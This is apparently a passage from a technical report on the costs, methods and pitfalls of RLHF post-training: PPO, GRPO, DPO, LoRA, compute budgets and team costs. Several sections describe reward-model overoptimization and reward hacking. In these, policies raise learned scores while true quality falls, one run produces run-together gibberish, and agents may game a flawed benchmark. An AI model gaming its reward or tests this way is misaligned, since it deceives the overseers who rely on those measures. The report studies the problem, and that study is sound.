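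Other small teams changed the method. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* describes a team that in 2024 loaded a single base model and represented the other three models as LoRA adapters. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) also used LoRA, and omitted a comparison with full PPO "due to its extreme cost".

### Why OpenAI called it cheap

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had come to nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They called the computing needed for alignment "modest" and argued that, for OpenAI's customers, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9, and the PPO run that produced InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining.

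Most of the 60 units may have gone on further training on GPT-3's original training text rather than on reinforcement learning. For every answer, the team mixed in eight passages of that text, about two million passages in all. If each passage filled the model's 2,000-token limit, training on them took about 51 units, by the standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 150 days to do 60 petaflop/s-days of work, which would cost about $11,000 at $3 an hour. But the four models wouldn't fit in one H100's memory. At the same 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 bytes per frozen parameter, InstructGPT's models needed about 3,260 GB, or 41 H100s, even though OpenAI limited the reward and value models to 6 billion parameters each. If all four had had 175 billion parameters, they would have needed 6,300 GB.

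The job was short but needed a lot of hardware at once. OpenAI was comparing it with pretraining, which it had already paid for, and had access to a large cluster. A small group downloads its base model for free, so it can't use the ratio to pretraining to judge what it can afford. It has to secure the 41 GPUs, and do so again whenever a run fails.

### One training step

Three widely used open frameworks are OpenRLHF, verl and Hugging Face's TRL. They organize the work differently, but each training step has the same four phases, described in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026).

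The policy first writes answers to a batch of prompts. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of verl in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 answers per step. This phase is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Frameworks usually use a specialized program such as vLLM, which generates many answers in parallel. According to vLLM's documentation, generation with TRL can run on its own GPUs or share them with training.

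The reward model or an automatic check then scores the finished answers. Under PPO, the reference model also calculates token probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model estimates the expected reward. These calculations are fast because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

In the third phase, the trainer updates the policy and, under PPO, the value model. Because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, the policy learns nothing when all eight answers get the same score, although generating them takes as much computing as generating any others.

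Finally, the framework copies the new parameters to the program that writes the answers. This takes little time, but the two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical parameters, and the update depends on those probabilities. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reduced the mismatch by doing the final layer's calculations at higher precision. This raised the maximum accuracy they expected training to reach on mathematics problems from 52% to 61%.

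| Setup | Writing answers | Scoring | Updating | Copying parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, PPO, 7B (2024) | 56% | 7% | 36% | 1% |
| OpenRLHF, PPO, 70B (2024) | 50% | 7% | 40% | 2% |
| verl, GRPO, 14B, mathematics (2025) | 72% | 5% | 23% | Not listed |
| verl, GRPO, 14B, programming (2025) | 66% | 13% | 21% | Not listed |
| verl, GRPO, 14B, judged by a language model (2025) | 71% | 7% | 22% | Not listed |

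The OpenRLHF figures come from Hu and colleagues and the verl figures from Gao and colleagues. Gholipour and colleagues timed a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 Huawei accelerators, using prompt and answer lengths from real customer traffic. Generating answers took 49% of each training step, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate reasoning. They also cite studies in which the share was 70%, 85% and over 90%, and attribute their lower figure to shorter answers.

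Hu and colleagues also report total times, which can be used to estimate the cost of an ordinary PPO run. Processing 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds on 16 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4,489 seconds on 32 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 80,000 prompts, the number they used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, would take about 160 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 3,100 for the larger. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $490 and $9,400. DeepSpeed-Chat, an older framework, took about twice as long on the same hardware, even after Hu and colleagues had tuned it.

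A single successful run of this kind was therefore within many university groups' budgets by 2024, provided that the answers were short.

### Longer answers

InstructGPT's answers were limited to 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often write ten times that. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), generating one batch of 32,000-token answers from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the GPUs reserved for training sit idle.

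The longest answers cause much of the delay. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three quarters of the answers were under about 1,100 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,000, and every GPU had to wait for them. To reduce the wait, they start about 25% more prompts and answers than a step needs, keep the ones that finish first, and save the slow prompts for occasional separate steps. Together with other scheduling changes, this made training 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as with verl.

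Many open frameworks can now generate answers and train the policy at the same time on separate GPUs. This reduces waiting, but some answers then come from a slightly older version of the policy, and developers have to limit how old that version can get. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let training run up to eight updates ahead of the version generating the answers.

The most detailed public accounts of how much computing long answers require come from Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model family. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured each GPU's power draw several times a second in every stage of training. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to cover the building's cooling and other overheads. Each size of Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version,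 which reasons first.

| Post-training specific to each version | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 4,646 kWh |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10,046 | 8,524 kWh |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 5,659 kWh |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | 98,464 kWh |

At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version took 17 times as much energy as the instruction version, which is the paper's headline figure. At 7 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.8. The headline figure also excludes a round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both versions went through. Including that round for both versions lowers the ratio at 32 billion parameters to about 4.

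Generating answers used 87% of the energy in the 32B Think version's own post-training. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training GPUs were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for them. By the paper's figures, the run used 68,500 GPU-hours to generate the roughly 18.7 billion tokens it trained on, or about 76 tokens per second for each GPU. In pretraining, each GPU processed about 1,600 tokens per second, more than twenty times as many.

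Reinforcement learning has therefore become a larger part of the total for some models:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | 60 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 100,000 GPU-hours | About 2.7 million GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | 5,700 GPU-hours | 1.05 million GPU-hours | 0.5% |
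| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 95,900 GPU-hours | 1.05 million GPU-hours | 9.1% |

The comparison is rough because the InstructGPT row is in calculations and the others are in GPU time, which includes time spent waiting. The figures for R1-Zero come from Khatri and colleagues. R1-Zero is a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

A group that mainly wants factual accuracy may not need an expensive run. A biography takes a few hundred tokens to write, and the experiments that used reinforcement learning to make biographies more accurate were run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The Instruct rows are therefore a better guide to such a project than the Think rows.

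### The runs nobody releases

The final training runs used a small part of Ai2's computing for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of the model's 8.3 million GPU-hours went to development, meaning trials of different settings and data, and failed runs. In an earlier study of models with less post-training, development took about half. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

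Experiments took up an even larger share of the computing for reinforcement learning. Ai2 used about 115,000 GPU-hours on the final runs for its released models and 1.3 million, about 11 times as many, on the experiments before them. These figures exclude the 4.9 million hours used to generate training data on a different type of GPU.

Ai2 was developing a new recipe. A group that copies a published one can skip many of the trials but will still need some, because a different base model or reward can require different settings. With only one trial hour for each final hour, the $490 run would cost $980 in total. At Ai2's ratio of trial hours to final hours, it would cost about $6,000.

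### What more computing buys

Before starting a long run, a group would like to know how much it will gain. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, probably more than any other published work on the question. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems it hadn't trained on. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

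$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of computing $C$, $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 61%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 45.5% after 10,000 hours, 50.7% after 20,000 and 58.2% after 100,000. The last 80,000 hours add 7.5 points, about half the gain from the first 10,000.

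To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that training recipes have different ceilings, and a recipe that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. Many popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling rather than the ceiling itself.

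A small group that wants to develop its own recipe but can afford only a few hundred GPU-hours per experiment can't use this method to tell which recipe will be best at scale. Khatri and colleagues ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting the curve, because including them made the fits less stable. Their shorter experiments took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the longer ones took 16,000. At $3 an hour, even the shorter ones would cost at least $10,500 each, and they ran on Nvidia's GB200s, which cost more to rent than H100s.

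Larger models can use computing more efficiently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that in the same study Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scout uses 17 billion parameters for each token but has about 109 billion in total. All of them must be in memory, so only groups that already have a large cluster can benefit from this efficiency.

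The existence of the ceiling is less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its own training runs with both an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a curve in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed results well but predict very different results for much longer runs. The mathematics results also do not carry over directly to RLHF. Checking answers against a known solution remains reliable however long training lasts, but a policy trained against a reward model can keep raising its score after its answers have stopped improving.

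Short runs can be worthwhile when the goal is narrow and the starting model is good. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a second round of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took fewer than 60 steps and about 41 GPU-hours on H100s, or about $120 at the same price. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a series of projects with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, organized around the runs that failed. Most of the published methods Verma tried to follow had been tested on much larger clusters, by teams that seldom described their failures.

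## What expertise is needed, and what do whole projects cost?

Open frameworks handle the mechanics of RLHF, so a group can start a PPO run with a few commands. It is harder to choose the prompts, tell the raters what a good answer is, notice when the policy is exploiting the reward model, and work out whether the finished model is any better. People who can do this are expensive, and on large projects their pay may exceed the cost of the GPUs.

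### Prompts, instructions and tests

At first, few of OpenAI's customers sent instructions to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write some, including tasks based on what people on the waiting list said they wanted to do. Once customers' prompts were available, the team put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the test measured how well the model served people whose requests it had never seen.

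A group that wants to make a model more accurate needs many questions with checkable answers. The model should get each question right only some of the time, so that there are right and wrong answers to compare.

OpenAI revised its instructions for raters throughout the project as it found confusing or inconsistent passages. In the version for the final evaluation, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading, and a good answer rejects the false premise. Without such a rule, a rater might reasonably reward the vague answer for its caution, and InstructGPT did learn to hedge when it shouldn't.

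Tests guide most of the later decisions. For Tülu 3, Ai2 chose tests covering factuality, knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety. It then trained about 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each to see which changes raised the scores, Lambert explains in The Cognitive Revolution's late-2024 interview, *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. Much of the work was adding data to improve one skill and checking that the others hadn't got worse.

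Test scores can be misleading. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that during work on Olmo 3, some models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to a bias in answer length. They also found that the worse of two SFT models could become much better than the other after DPO, so a team that tested each stage separately would have discarded it.

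### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is what the KL penalty guards against: the learned score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in their place. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them gold scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The team then trained policies against these smaller models and recorded both scores. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under PPO, the gold score followed the curve

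$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. The gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. The score falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100, and at about 148 the policy is no better than the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.3 instead, the score peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of about 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so a better reward model lets a team train for longer and gain more.

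Some of the gap between the two scores comes from chance errors, because many answers with very high learned scores are ones the reward model happened to overrate. In their analysis, these errors alone would only slow the gains. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data, which is also why preference data becomes outdated.

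The KL penalty gave no more protection than ending the run sooner would have, because it made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. More data helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times helped less than having four times as many.

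Their formula also gives a reason to buy data in rounds. If a team covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the final score rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the first example, a second round would add about 1.2 to the peak of 1.8 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

A recent result links the safe amount of training to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

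$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the team allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Under this rule, going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the gain by only about 3%, for at least $250,000 at Lambert's prices.

The rule fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a model with PPO. Gao and colleagues had found that, for the same improvement, PPO uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers, so a team using PPO can't simply set $K$ to $\log M$.

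Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

These curves are probably optimistic for factual accuracy. The gold model stands in for the raters, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the raters' mistakes. Truthfulness could start to fall while the raters' approval is still rising. Wen and colleagues' models, for instance, became more convincing without becoming more accurate. A team therefore needs to test its model on questions with known answers, kept out of training, to decide when to stop.

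### Small details

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization work from scratch. They chose summaries because they are short and fairly easy to judge. The project succeeded, and GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But they had to identify more than 20 details that affect the result, many of them easy to miss:

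- Training programs add padding tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Many programs reuse the end-of-text token for this. Because training ignores padding, the model then never learns to stop, and its summaries often run on.
- Dropout, a common technique, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes the probability of the same answer vary from one calculation to the next, which upsets both the KL penalty and PPO's updates.
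- The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token. If an answer is cut off before that token, its score means nothing, so the team gave such answers a fixed score of −1.

A run with one of these faults can finish without any error message.

Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL deduction, but GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from these two less than 20% of the time. When the team read the summaries, it found words run together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The KL divergence had been unusually high, at about 50 and 85.

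The reward model's training had looked stable. The 1-billion-parameter version predicted 63% of raters' choices on new comparisons, compared with 69% for the largest version. Yet it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

OpenAI also had trouble with reward models, despite its experience. It gave up on a 175-billion-parameter version that might have predicted raters' choices better, partly because training was unstable. Ouyang and colleagues used a smaller model instead. Its results changed little when they varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) by up to 50%, but it quickly overfitted when they trained it on the comparisons more than once.

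The choice of learning rate also delayed the adoption of DPO. In *Tülu 3*, the essay that announced the model of that name, Lambert recalls that researchers introduced DPO in May 2023, but the first influential models to use it did not appear until the autumn. Those models all depended on a lower learning rate.

### Teams and total costs

Buying data also takes experience. In an August 2024 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert writes that his team at Hugging Face "failed on a small paid data contract". He mentions this while doubting that preference data collected for one model can be transferred to another. He gives neither the price nor the cause of the failure, so this is only an anecdote. But if the data doesn't transfer, a buyer with a small contract may have no money left to collect more for the next model.

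At the start of 2025, Lambert published rough estimates on Interconnects of what whole post-training projects had cost, based mainly on the number of staff and the price of data. He had helped lead Tülu 3, but he was guessing from outside about Meta's models.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence by disclosing how long the cluster was in use, and converts that time to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour. The cheapest disclosed project from 2026 is *Puro-2B*, in which a small laboratory trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards.

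| Project | Cost | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Well under $1 million | Supervised fine-tuning only | Lambert's estimate |
| Llama 2 (2023) | $10–20 million | All post-training, including 1.4 million comparisons and safety work | Lambert's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Over $50 million | All post-training, with a team of about 200 | Lambert's estimate |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Over $1 million | All post-training, with no human data bought | Lambert's estimate |
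| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | $2.75 million | 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including pretraining | Disclosed time, assumed price |
| Puro-2B (2026) | Under $5,090 | Mostly pretraining | Disclosed |

Salaries could account for most of the cost of both Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. Two hundred people at $250,000 a year would cost Meta $50 million annually, before any data or computing. Lambert says his figure for Llama 3.1 could be much too low. Tülu 3 took 10 to 20 people roughly four months. Fifteen people at $200,000 a year would cost $1 million over that time. A university group could spend less because it pays its students far less, but it would still need them for months.

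Olmo 3's $2.75 million covers only computing. Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days, and the nine days of post-training cost about $440,000 at the same rate. Those nine days included a good deal of repeated work. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs. An unstable cluster stretched the DPO runs over several days, and the five days of reinforcement learning included at least one day lost to faults. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to search for the best settings for a new base model because the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to predict them.

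The $2.75 million leaves out salaries, the development of the recipe on smaller models, and a further 21 days on 224 GPUs that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 21 days would add about $226,000. At the same rate, the 8.3 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the whole project would cost about $16.6 million, six times the published figure, though Ai2 didn't use the same type of GPU for everything.

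*Puro-2B* used about 22,500 GPU-hours, so its total cost works out to less than 23 cents per GPU-hour. That total is a poor guide to the cost of RLHF because most of the money was spent on pretraining.

### How much easier is it now?

As of late 2026, a small group needs much less know-how to repeat a published recipe than it did in 2023. Lambert's textbook and course are free online, Huang and colleagues released their code, and Ai2 released its code for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Using someone else's recipe also saves compute, since developing one can easily take 10 to 100 times as much as the final runs, according to Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*.

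But published recipes go out of date quickly. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) say that recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three, as developers moved to training many specialists and merging them. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, written when he left Ai2 in 2026, Lambert judges that fully open recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further behind. Older methods still work for accurate short answers, so this matters less to a group that wants those than to one that wants to match the best agents.

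Coordinating a large project is difficult even for people who know the methods. While finishing Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, Lambert sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2, and his colleagues gave him an award for it called "The Cat Herder". After Olmo 3, he never got another big post-training project started there.

AI coding agents can now do part of the technical work. *PostTrainBench* gave agents a small base model, a benchmark to improve and ten hours on one H100, without suggesting a method. The best agent's models averaged 27.9%, versus 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. On the narrower task of calling software functions, one agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%. Newer agents have since overtaken those tested, such as Claude Code with Opus 4.6, so the overall gap is probably smaller now.

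An agent can probably find a faulty padding token faster than a graduate student can. But the agents in *PostTrainBench* were given a benchmark that defined success, while a group that wants a more truthful model has to build its own. If that benchmark rewards confident answers or fails to penalize invented details, a capable agent will need only hours to produce a model that sounds confident or makes things up.

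## How far do simpler algorithms and AI raters cut the cost?

A group that can't afford the full PPO recipe can replace or remove parts of it. DPO needs no reward model and generates no answers during training. GRPO removes the value model, and LoRA removes most of the memory needed for training. AI feedback replaces paid raters with a language model. Each method leaves other costs in place, and researchers have tested them mostly on mathematics and general helpfulness, much less on factual accuracy.

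### DPO: the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the reweighting formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the SFT model. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula can't be used directly. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

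$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big).$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and $\ell_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. Both depend only on the probabilities the two models give to existing answers, so training works much like supervised fine-tuning, except that each example is a pair of answers.

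Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy now gives the preferred answer 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected answer about a twentieth (a log-ratio of −3). The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.47$, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0. The more wrong the model still is about the pair, the more weight the next adjustment gets: 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, but 0.62 at a margin of −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

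DPO doesn't reduce the cost of preference pairs, since somebody still has to judge them. It also needs the reference model, at least to calculate that model's probabilities once. Later variants relax these requirements. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists SimPO, which drops the reference model, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. KTO is well suited to improving factual accuracy, because a checker can often mark an answer as wrong without having a better one to compare it with.

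### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons have mostly favoured PPO, though often by a small margin.

One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same loss as +2 and −3, although with the first pair the policy produces the preferred answer only about 2% as often as the reference model does. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones that no rater has seen. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never gives the third. A rater prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the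 policy stops giving the second answer, even if it gives the third 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference model never gives would be infinite. If the first two answers are a right and a wrong date, the third might be a date that the model made up.

No real language model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the problem is milder in practice. Xu and colleagues ran a small simulation in which DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 11% to 23%. They also found that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. PPO needed careful settings, including large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy.

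Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on each of five preference data sets. The best of these was UltraFeedback, which consists of ratings by GPT-4.

| Score | Tülu 2 before | DPO on UltraFeedback | PPO on UltraFeedback | PPO minus DPO, average of five data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
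| Knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 | −2.5 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 | +1.3 |
| Programming | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 | +2.9 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 | +0.1 |
| Average | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | +0.7 |

PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points is small compared with the effect of the choice of data. Across 14 data sets, average scores for models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A group that has to choose between better data and a more elaborate algorithm should usually spend on the data.

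On truthfulness, DPO did better on four of the five data sets and PPO did better on UltraFeedback. Most of the average gap comes from Nectar, where DPO led by 8 points. The knowledge score stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 on all 14 data sets. This fits OpenAI's GPT-4 results, where preference training made the model less likely to repeat misconceptions but didn't add to its knowledge. DPO produces this kind of gain at as low a cost as any other method.

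Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell after training on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, but Ivison and colleagues' result seems to contradict this. When they trained Tülu 2 on the full set with DPO, its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.6 to 65.6. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues first fine-tuned their models to imitate the preferred responses, and most of the loss in truthfulness came at that stage. Tülu 2 had already learned to answer from other examples. The comparisons in an old data set may therefore still be useful for training even if its answers are no longer good enough to imitate.

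### Where fresh answers still win

DPO usually trains on answers collected beforehand, often from other models, while PPO and GRPO train on answers the policy has just written. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference between the methods comes from this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the answer generator received the policy's latest parameters. For open-ended requests, a publicly available reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained one right answer and one wrong one.

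| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers generated once | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new parameters every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new parameters every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new parameters every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training on freshly generated answers mattered much more than choosing between DPO and GRPO. Even when the model generating the answers was updated only every 100 steps, DPO reached 58.9% on the mathematics test, as good as any other setting. A group can therefore generate answers in large batches, which is easier to organize than generating new ones at every training step. The AlpacaEval figures need some caution because they reflect GPT-4's judgment of how good an answer seems and don't measure whether its facts are right.

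Refreshing the answers brings back much of the cost that DPO had removed. The policy has to generate text again, and something has to judge the new answers within seconds, which people can't do. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 Nvidia H200s, eight of them for generating answers. A sensible compromise for a small group is to have its own model answer the prompts once, get the answers judged, run DPO, and then repeat these steps once or twice.

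### GRPO: comparing answers with each other

PPO needs the value model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good answer from an easy question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaces this estimate with an average. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the others':

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

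Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative, with the same clipping as in PPO. The KL penalty moves from the reward into the loss. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model: it is about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because it has to predict a value at every token, while the reward usually comes only at the last one.

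GRPO can train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. The policy responds to an obscure question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The mean score is −0.375, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.44 and becomes more likely. On an easier question, with six right answers, one wrong one and one "I don't know", the mean is 0.625, so "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.90 and becomes less likely. The group average serves as an estimate of whether the model knows the answer, but the method works only if the model already abstains sometimes.

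Generating answers remains the main expense, and GRPO can increase it. Lambert notes that GRPO is often run with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because it measures each answer's advantage only relative to the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

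GRPO still needs a source of rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, although people now associate GRPO with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO in general post-training, where it brought the model closer to human preferences. A group that uses GRPO with a learned reward model has the same problems with that model as it would with PPO.

The original formula has a flaw that matters for accuracy. It divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this favours long wrong answers, and that a corrected version called Dr. GRPO removes the division. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives too much weight to questions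 the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and neither change adds any cost.

### LoRA: training a small addition

LoRA freezes the model and trains a small correction to each of its weight matrices. If $W$ is one such matrix, the adapted model uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Only these need gradients and running averages, which take up most of the memory in ordinary training.

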